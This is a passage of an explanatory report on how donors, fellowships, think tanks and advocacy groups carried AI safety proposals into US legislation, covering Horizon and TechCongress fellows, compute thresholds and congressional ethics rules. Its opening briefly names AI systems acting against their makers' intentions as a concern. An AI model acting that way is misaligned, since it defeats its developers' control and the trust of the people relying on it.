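# How fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups carried AI safety ideas into legislation

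## How outsiders take part in writing laws, and the AI safety ideas on offer

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field worry about deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help develop a biological weapon, and about systems that act against their makers' intentions. Around 2022, part of the field began working on American legislation. Donors paid for experts to work in congressional offices, research institutes supplied officials with policy text, and advocacy groups brought bills to state legislatures. By the middle of 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI since the start of the year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

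### From an idea to a federal statute

Almost anyone can start a federal bill, including a member of Congress, an aide, an agency, a reporter, a citizen or an interest group. According to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members and their staff, any of them may help draft the text, but only a member may introduce it. The member may add the words "by request" after his or her name to acknowledge that the request came from outside, but is not required to.

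Nearly every House office takes its text to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, though no House rule requires it. The nonpartisan attorneys there turn a policy into statutory language, often over several drafts. *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel* explains that they serve members and committees, and that citizens with ideas should go to their representatives. The attorneys also keep all their communications confidential. An outsider's paragraph therefore reaches them only through a sympathetic House office, and there is usually no public record of who wrote it, which makes it hard to credit a federal provision to a particular group.

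Introducing a bill is easy. House members each introduced an average of about 20 bills and resolutions per two-year Congress between 1973 and 2020, or more than 8,000 per Congress in the House alone. The Speaker refers each one to a committee, and most stop there because the committee's chair decides which bills get formal attention. A long list of bills that echo a group's ideas is therefore weak evidence of influence, and a chair's decision to take one up is much better evidence.

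The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes several ways outsiders can take part at the committee stage. At a hearing, witnesses make short oral statements and submit longer written ones. Members and staff also hold informal briefings, and a bill can advance without a hearing. The most important step is the markup, the meeting where committee members vote on changes. The chair chooses whether to start from the original bill or an entirely new draft, and members can replace the whole text with a substitute. The committee can therefore discard everything an outsider wrote for the original bill, or adopt new text from an outsider who had no part in it.

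The House considers most bills under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. The Rules Committee sets the terms for other bills, usually allowing only amendments selected in advance. In the Senate, amendments usually do not have to relate to the bill's subject, so a senator can try to attach an AI provision to an unrelated bill, but ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

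### The California version

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, helps draft it and lobbies for it.

The chart in the California State Senate's *How a bill becomes law in California* begins with a citizen, group or legislator suggesting a law. Whoever suggests it must persuade one of the state's 120 legislators to become its author. Every measure then goes through the state's Office of Legislative Counsel. Its attorneys review and finalise the language even when an outside group has already written it, according to Capitol Weekly's *The life cycle of a bill in the California Legislature*. The bill normally waits 30 days in print before a policy committee hears it, and about 80 per cent of bills also go to a fiscal committee.

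Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis explaining how the bill would change existing law. The analysis typically lists the organisations for and against the bill, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. A letter from a small nonprofit can therefore put its name in front of every member who votes. At the hearing, the bill's author presents it, and the California State Assembly's chart lists citizens, experts and lobbyists among those who testify. The committee may pass the bill, defeat it, or pass it with amendments, and the bill may be amended several times. Most bills need a simple majority to pass on the floor, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

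The other chamber repeats the sequence. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must vote again to accept the changes. The governor generally has 12 days to act on a bill, or 30 days for the measures, usually at least 750, that arrive at the end of a session. The governor may also let a bill become law without signing it. California recognises outside groups' role in this process and publishes the committee analyses, so an observer can follow a group's part in a bill far more easily there than in Congress.

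### Why Congress lacked technical staff

A congressional aide who wanted independent help with an AI bill in 2023 had few places to go inside Congress. Before 1995, the obvious place was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to depend less on the executive branch's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the agency produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Committee chairs could order the work, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, supervised it. In fiscal year 1995, the agency had $21.3 million and a legal limit of 143 staff.

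Congress defunded the office in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Critics had complained for years that its studies came too late for the votes they were meant to inform, that some were biased and that other agencies could do the same work. Congress never repealed the office's statute, and in 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out. According to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast, the changes of the Gingrich years also moved expertise from committees towards the House leadership.

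Part of the work went to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

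The loss of the old office probably explains less than its admirers suggest. It was designed to inform committees without recommending particular policies, and its assessments were slow. Even if it had survived, it would not have been on hand to help an aide who had to comment on draft text within days. That work falls to members' own staff, and the House has trouble keeping them. Turnover in 2021 was 55 per cent higher than in 2020. The House then raised office budgets by 21 per cent and set a minimum salary of $45,000, but turnover in 2022 was still near its highest in decades, as Hetrick reported in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* (2023) for LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional employment.

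Office budgets have been flat since 2023. Awan used House pay records in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* to show how offices responded. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides, the usual first jobs of a congressional career, fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, while interns and other temporary staff grew to about 19 per cent of the workforce. Turnover is lower in the Senate, where LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* gives a turnover index of 0.29 for 2025, against 0.72 in the House.

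Some evidence goes against the idea of a steady decline. Petersen and Eckman (2016), in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016*, found that the median time people spent in a job had not changed for 13 of 16 common House positions and had lengthened for the other three. They counted a promotion as the end of a stay, so their figures measure time in a post, not a whole career. Still, the figures suggest that short stays were normal well before the pandemic made matters worse. When the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress on how it operates, surveyed senior staff in late 2023, many measures of the institution's capacity had improved since early 2022, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*.

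Congressional aides who lacked technical expertise turned to the companies for help. Travis Moore, who later founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, told Bordelon about his own experience for *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), a Politico investigation. About a decade earlier, as legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". The companies' presence has grown since. By Transformer's count, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that aides now come to him knowing only that their boss "wants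 to do something on AI".

### The safety ideas of 2022 and 2023

People from the AI safety field had a fairly short list of proposals for such a boss. Most were borrowed from aviation, finance or drug regulation, and few have a single inventor. They usually targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

Licensing, the most demanding idea, would require a company to get a government permit before training or releasing a frontier model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency with the power to approve certain algorithms before they were sold. The idea reached a much wider public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems. Critics replied that licences would protect the companies that could most easily get them.

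Any rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers, and the usual answer is a compute threshold: legal duties begin above a set amount of training computation. Developers can estimate that amount before they start. For the standard type of language model it is roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26, the main threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Yonadav Shavit had worked out earlier that year, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, how governments could verify rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. The weakness of the measure is that it tracks effort and not danger.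 As methods improve, a later model can do the same things with less computation and slip under the line.

Reporting rules require AI companies to share information but let them decide whether to release a model. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, went further and proposed registration and reporting requirements for developers. A law of this kind would require a developer to tell an agency about a large training run and share the results of its safety tests. The paper also lists whistleblower protection as a way to help regulators learn what happens inside companies. Such protection bars employers from punishing staff who report a danger. Congress gave similar protection to employees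 of public companies after the Enron scandal.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for limiting catastrophic risks. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and which results will trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models and later became METR, promoted the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. A legislature can require a developer to write such a plan, to publish it or to follow it, and these requirements differ a good deal in how much they burden the developer.

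*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, urged developers to share accounts of AI failures, as airlines do with near misses, and called for work on how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay. In a statute, incident sharing becomes a deadline for telling an agency about a serious incident, and auditing becomes a duty to let an independent examiner check whether the company does what it claims.

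### Charities, lobbying affiliates and Open Philanthropy

American tax law affects who can lobby for such ideas and how much. Most research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3). Their donors can deduct gifts from their taxes, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying to a minor part of its work. A charity can replace that vague standard with a fixed limit of 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of spending and smaller percentages of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. One that spends $2 million a year can use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying.

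A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Many groups therefore run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a lobbying affiliate called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

A charity under the fixed limits on lobbying must count a message to a legislator or aide as lobbying if it takes a view on specific legislation. It doesn't have to count nonpartisan analysis that presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, or technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. An institute can therefore work closely with the people drafting a law and report little or no lobbying.

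Much of the money for AI safety work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell. It also funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic prevention. It has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI.

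### Three routes into legislation

A fellowship programme pays a specialist to work in a legislative office, an agency or a think tank for a fixed term. In Congress, the fellow reports to a member or committee and may be present when staff decide a bill's wording.

Research institutes work from outside the legislature by publishing analysis, answering questions from legislative staff and sometimes writing model bills, which are complete statutory texts that any legislator can introduce.

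An advocacy group starts with the bill it wants. In California, it finds a legislator to author the bill, helps draft it, and lobbies for it through both chambers until it reaches the governor.

The same donor can pay for more than one of these. Open Philanthropy's best-known investment in Congress was in fellows. Bordelon reported that it funded them through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

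## How a funded fellowship places an expert in a congressional office

The Horizon fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy. In 2019 its founder, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot, was hiring staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He kept finding people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them seemed risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in an interview for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he had never run a nonprofit and had no charity that could accept a grant. Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis while he ran it.

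### Who pays

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, called this sum Horizon's seed funding, which is only loosely right because the money went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations and running costs. It came to an average of about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Ten of them went to think tanks and three to executive agencies. Only two worked in Congress, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science.

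Horizon then became an independent charity, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million for general support, more than the roughly $9.7 million Horizon spent from 2022 to 2024. Granted AI, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings, dates the gift to 2023. But Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of Horizon's filings, shows income of $11.9 million in 2022 and only $4.4 million in 2023, so Horizon probably recorded the gift in 2022, when the foundation promised it.

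Horizon's more recent donors are harder to identify. Its revenue in 2024 was $13.1 million, and Grantable lists $7.5 million of that from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, together more than four-fifths of the total. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor puts money into an account, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The public filing names the charity that manages the account instead of the donor. Some of Horizon's smaller supporters are publicly known, including the Packard Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

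Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to the fundraising website fundsforNGOs. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also refuses donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. Outsiders can't easily check a rule about donors' motives. A donor who worries about AI can also follow the rule and still get much of what it wants, just by paying for AI specialists to enter government. Good Ventures filed the 2022 grant under biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

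Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, another compilation of filings, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). All three also run fellowships, so the programmes are not entirely separate.

### Recruitment and selection

Horizon advertises each cohort about a year before the fellows start work. Under its call for 2027, which Binghamton University's careers office reprinted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants need expertise in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology. They can show it through a job, a degree, research or serious self-study, and they don't need policy experience. They choose among placements in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

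Horizon pays fellows according to experience. For 2027, the standard salary is $130,000 for people with a PhD or at least three years of relevant work. Junior fellows earn $78,000, but Horizon places them only in think tanks. A new senior level pays at least $190,000 to people with 12 or more years of experience. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

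These rates have risen quickly. Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. That year, Zwetsloot said that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would never work for a government salary afterwards. The new rates make it harder for Horizon to follow that principle. Most congressional aides earn well under $130,000, so a fellow who moves onto the host office's payroll will often have to take a pay cut.

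Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Zwetsloot told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Horizon looks for motivation for public service and a mixture of ambition and humility. The fellows include lawyers and people with doctorates in machine learning.

Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but where it advertises still affects who applies. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed the previous year's call, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under AI safety, information security and biosecurity. Readers of that board are probably more worried about catastrophic risks than the average engineer is. But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published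 essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. This suggests the fellows are not a uniform group, though it doesn't show how many hold each view.

### Training and matching

The fellows train part-time and mostly online from January to March, while keeping their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works, write practice memos and analyse policies, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also listed training in "AI and biosecurity policy debates". The 2027 description mentions only the workings of government and practical skills. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon does not teach fellows any policy position. A course on AI policy debates could still influence which problems they consider important, but Horizon's public descriptions are too brief to show whether it does.

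Matching takes up April and May. The fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon says most fellows receive several offers and nearly all find a place.

TechCongress, which places technologists only in Congress, describes the hosting process in *How to host a fellow*. In late January, it emails House and Senate offices the names and biographies of the new cohort. Over about two and a half weeks, offices interview whomever they like and make offers as they would to an intern, without needing TechCongress's approval. The office pays nothing, but it cannot take TechCongress fellows two years in a row because the ethics rules do not allow a fellow to stand in for regular staff.

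Neither Horizon nor its donors can assign a fellow to a particular senator, because the office and the fellow must both agree to the placement. This protects the member's control over the staff, but it also makes influence hard to measure. A senator who already plans to restrict chip exports has good reason to choose someone who understands chips, and that person has good reason to accept. If the office introduces a chip bill six months later, the fellow may have prompted it, or may have joined the office because the bill was already planned.

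The Horizon Institute for Public Service has a fairly small presence in Congress. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon put its total number of fellows since 2022 at more than 80. If both counts are right, fewer than one in five had gone to Congress. Past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

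### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

Programmes of this kind existed before Zwetsloot's. Travis Moore, the former aide who had to ask a technology company for help with a cybersecurity bill, modelled TechCongress on a fellowship that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation runs for health professionals. In its first decade or so, TechCongress placed 140 people, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. When Moore was planning it in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked the idea, but most people he spoke to in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office.

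TechCongress takes no corporate money and recruits generalists. The subjects it suggests for its Congressional Innovation Fellows include encryption, facial recognition, health records and election security. Early-career fellows in 2027 will get $6,500 a month from January to October, equivalent to $78,000 a year. A Horizon fellow might earn $52,000 more than that.

AI has become the main subject for many TechCongress fellows. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements for the year: eight with Democratic members or committee staff, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the 15 descriptions mention AI. The work they describe includes data centres and energy, the future of jobs, national security and, for a fellow with Senator Brian Schatz, AI governance. TechCongress placed as many people in Congress that year as the Washington Examiner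 counted for Horizon in total.

The AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships are much older and broader. AAAS, the largest general scientific society in the United States, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Scientific and engineering societies sponsor most of the congressional fellows, so a physics society may pay for a physicist who then works on energy or defence. Many more AAAS fellows go to executive agencies, where they can often renew for a second year. The programme is mainly for people with doctorates in science or engineering, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post for readers comparing it with Horizon and TechCongress. In 2023, AAAS created a separate cohort of AI fellows for Congress, which soon became part of a controversy in the press.

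Horizon differs from these programmes mainly in its focus on AI and biotechnology and in having started with a single dominant donor. Fellowship programmes had already been placing outside specialists in congressional offices for half a century.

### What fellows do all day

Fellows do much the same work as other policy staff, usually including work on legislation. TechCongress expects its fellows to research issues, explain them to members and aides, prepare hearings and markups, build coalitions and write legislation. They report to a senior staffer in the office, such as the legislative director. The American Political Science Association's *Congressional Fellowship Placements* lists similar duties for its own fellows, including developing legislation and drafting testimony.

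Lars Erik Schönander, a former fellow, spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped draw up proposals for renewing the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small companies federal money to turn research into products. He said in TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows* that part of his day was policy research, which meant "actually coming up with legislation" and sometimes reading reports by the Congressional Research Service. Victoria Houed, another former fellow, hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She told Roll Call that she had worked on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas and had helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

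Both accounts come from TechCongress fellows, and neither concerns AI safety. The public record on Horizon's fellows is thinner and less specific. In one profile, Horizon credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls". In another, it describes a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, who researched whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Zwetsloot's example from the first cohort was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. None of these descriptions connects a fellow to a particular clause in a bill.

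### After the fellowship

Horizon's most quoted result is the share of fellows who stay in policy. In its call for 2026, it said that "more than 90%" had moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Further down the same page it gave a figure of 100 per cent, but that also counted people who had gone on to graduate programmes. The call for 2027 uses only the lower figure. Policy jobs can include jobs at think tanks, so neither figure measures how many former fellows work in Congress.

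Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, interviewed several current and former fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, and the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter the field. Founders Pledge still judged it too early to assess the effect on careers with confidence. The effect is also hard to isolate because Horizon selects people who want careers in public service, many of whom might have entered government anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more informative than the percentage of fellows who stayed in the field.

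Moore gives a lower figure for TechCongress, with about two-thirds of its fellows moving into public service or nonprofit work. The two programmes define success differently, so the figures don't show which does better. TechCongress pays particular attention to whether the host office hires a fellow permanently, which is a demanding standard because the office then has to pay the salary from its own budget.

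These later careers may matter more than the fellowship year. A former fellow who becomes a committee's technology specialist can work on several bills over many years, with Congress paying the salary. The Washington Examiner treats such job offers as a way for Horizon's influence to persist, and Horizon openly promises them to applicants and donors. Whether one sees a network of influence or a successful training program depends partly on whether former fellows act on their funders' priorities, which employment figures do not show.

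### The newer AI programmes

By 2026, AI fellowships had expanded well beyond the original model. Horizon opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start almost immediately. Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships and grants, describes the work as AI security in executive branch offices, so the program does not place fellows in Congress.

The Foundation for American Innovation, the right-of-centre think tank where Samuel Hammond works, instead uses its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship to train mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. It also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Hammond told Transformer that the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right. Training existing aides avoids the question of who pays their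 salaries, but an outside group still chooses the teachers and the reading.

The largest sign of demand comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit in Washington. In October 2026 it announced a new cohort for its AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, chosen from 3,700 applicants, according to *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows will write detailed policy proposals on subjects such as how the government should evaluate frontier models before using them. When Moore was planning TechCongress, the technology industry doubted whether technical people would take this kind of work, but those doubts now look out of date.

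Even supporters of fellowships doubt they should be permanent. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs the expertise in-house and that fellowships are too small to meet the need. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, broadly favours them, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for "brain power" that it could hire.

### Looking for a fellow's hand in a bill

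Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China, and Horizon's early money came from donors close to that movement. The Washington Examiner linked these facts and asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office did not respond.

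While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia and its relationship with China. The fellow was therefore in the office while it was developing its position on chips. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes some involvement in the bill plausible, since an office would normally ask its technology specialist for advice on a technical bill.

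That falls well short of showing that the fellow wrote the bill. The Washington Examiner's article does not establish whether the fellow was still in the office when the staff drafted it, or whether the fellow's work covered chips. Nobody has produced a draft, a memo or a statement by a colleague that links the fellow to the text. Horizon replied that the host office directs its fellows' work entirely, which could be true whether the fellow wrote the bill on instruction or never saw it. An unanswered press inquiry is also weak evidence, because congressional offices ignore many of them.

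Banks also had his own reasons. National security conservatives want to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military, with or without encouragement from effective altruists. The evidence shows at most that his office had a Horizon fellow available at about the time it took up the issue. The same bill might well have followed if the senator had hired a chip specialist from a defence company instead.

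The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final act in December 2025. Nvidia had opposed the bill. Even if the fellow had drafted all of it, it would have failed in those negotiations, where fellows have little power.

A fellow's presence in a congressional office is weak evidence that the fellow worked on a particular bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models. Trahan had a TechCongress fellow at the time, but TechCongress gives the fellow's subject as consumer protection with a focus on privacy. The fellow may still have contributed to the draft, since hosts can change a fellow's portfolio.

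A fellow's influence is limited because the member decides what to introduce and a senior aide decides what the member sees. Houed was surprised that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service counted for more than good ideas. Fellows usually arrive without congressional experience and have to learn these things before they are of much use.

Fellows can have more influence than their low rank suggests. House offices have few experienced policy staff, and a busy legislative director may accept a specialist's wording of a technical definition because nobody else in the office can improve on it. Fellows probably have the most influence over technical details, such as what counts as an advanced chip, and the least over whether the member wants a bill at all. Horizon's new senior fellows may have more say over both, since Horizon intends them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

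Time limits fellows' work more firmly. Horizon's congressional fellows serve for 12 months, with the possibility of a second term, but a bill can take a full two-year Congress or be reintroduced in several. TechCongress's 2027 fellows will leave in October, before Congress usually settles the text of the annual defence act in December.

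## The ethics rules for congressional staff paid by outside organisations

Congress bars private money from paying for its official work, so fellows on outside salaries work under an exception. In March 1977, the House banned "unofficial office accounts", which were private supplements to members' official budgets. The commission that proposed the ban wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. Two months later, a House ethics panel decided that free labour was no different from cash but exempted educational programmes, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). To qualify, a programme must benefit the participant more than the office and must not give undue advantage to special interest groups.

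The Senate has a similar ban, Rule 38, and a similar exception. Supporters usually argue that fellowships help with the shortage of expertise in Congress, but an office may accept a fellow only if the programme exists mainly to educate the fellow.

### The Senate rules

Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational. If a fellow with outside pay works for more than four weeks, the supervisor must publicly report who pays and how much. The reports are due when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves. A fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

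Highly paid fellows have to disclose their own finances too. In 2025, this requirement applied to anyone who worked in the Senate for more than 60 days at a rate of $150,160 a year or more. Horizon's standard salary is below that threshold, but its new senior salary is well above it.

The main restriction is that a fellow whose pay or expenses come primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict between their duties to the Senate and to their sponsor.

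The Senate's rules are much looser for outsiders who don't work in its offices. Senators and their staff may accept research, memos and legislative language from any organisation, as long as they don't direct or control its work. A think tank can therefore email a draft clause to a Senate office without any of the reports required for a fellow.

### The House rules

The House Ethics Committee defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education programme who works temporarily in a House office while a sponsoring employer keeps paying their usual salary. This definition fits an engineer on loan from a laboratory better than a technologist who has quit a job to join a fellowship. But the committee doesn't seem to insist on a salary from an employer, since it approves a visiting fellow who lives on a programme stipend in one of its worked examples.

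House offices should not give fellows duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. Another of the ethics committee's examples uses a looser test, allowing a drug company's scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee on the company's salary if she does not work on legislation that will "directly benefit" the company. Working on a bill to speed up drug approvals in general might be allowed under that test but not under the stricter one.

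Members may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices, though they may choose among its participants. Paid fellows must follow the same conduct rules as House employees. But the committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people the House does not employ, so the member is responsible.

The enforcement cases in the manual concern volunteers and unofficial advisers. In one, the committee faulted Newt Gingrich for his use of volunteers while he was assembling his staff for the speakership. In a later case, an investigative subcommittee found that an outside organisation's employee had regularly advised Gingrich on policy. The subcommittee warned members against letting outsiders replace or supplement their official staff, but brought no charge over the arrangement, which had already ended.

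House offices do not have to tell the public who pays a fellow, according to *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, a 2016 investigation by the independent watchdog Project On Government Oversight. That still appears to be true. The section on fellows in the House Ethics Committee's 2022 manual, which was on the committee's website at the end of August 2026, contains no reporting requirement. Under that section, the sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, but the office does not have to publish the letter. This is strong evidence, but the manual might not include a more recent House rule.

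### Donors behind a nonprofit

The Senate's restriction is easy to apply when an oil company lends an employee to an energy committee, but harder when a foundation funds a nonprofit that pays the fellow. If the nonprofit counts as the funder, the restriction may not apply, because a charity is not obviously a "company, individual, or industry". If the foundation counts as the funder, somebody has to decide whether "primarily" refers to the fellow's salary, the programme's budget or the nonprofit's whole income, and over what period.

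The Senate Ethics Committee states the restriction more broadly in a question-and-answer section further down the page, where it says that a fellow in a programme "funded by an outside entity" may not work on issues related to that entity's interests. This version covers nonprofits and drops the word "primarily", so a programme with a dozen small donors might have to consider the interests of all of them. The committee does not say which version applies.

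The word "industry" leaves another gap. It plainly covers five chip companies that each pay a fifth of a programme's costs, but in its ordinary sense it does not cover five foundations that share a view about AI, even if their money has the same effect on which experts reach Congress.

The disclosure forms do little to help, because a programme does not have to reveal its donors. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a follow-up investigation from 2018, gives the example of the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies. Its fellows correctly named the institute as their source of pay, but the forms did not show that the institute's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute.

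### Policy goals as interests

Neither chamber's guidance makes clear whether a foundation's policy goal counts as an "interest" in the way a company's profit does. A donor who wants stricter AI rules may not profit from them, but may care about them more than many companies care about any one bill.

POGO took the broad view, treating fellows as having an apparent conflict when their work matched their sponsor's published policy positions. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, Stretton argued that funding a position in order to push "a particular policy perspective" harms Congress. The argument has some force, because the 1977 exception was for education, and a donor who pays for a fellow in the hope of changing a law is not paying for education.

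The broad reading would forbid too much. Scientific societies have policy positions on most subjects their members understand, so a nuclear engineer funded by a society could hardly work on nuclear energy. The ethics committees do not seem to go that far. AAAS told POGO that staff from both committees typically brief its congressional fellows on the rules, and scientific societies sponsor many of those fellows. If the committees thought a society's policy positions ruled out work in its field, they would presumably have told the fellows, and the programme would look very different. The narrow, financial reading is therefore closer to current practice, though the committees have not spelled it out in their guidance. Critics later raised the same question about Horizon's fellows and the AAAS cohort in AI.

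### What the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers

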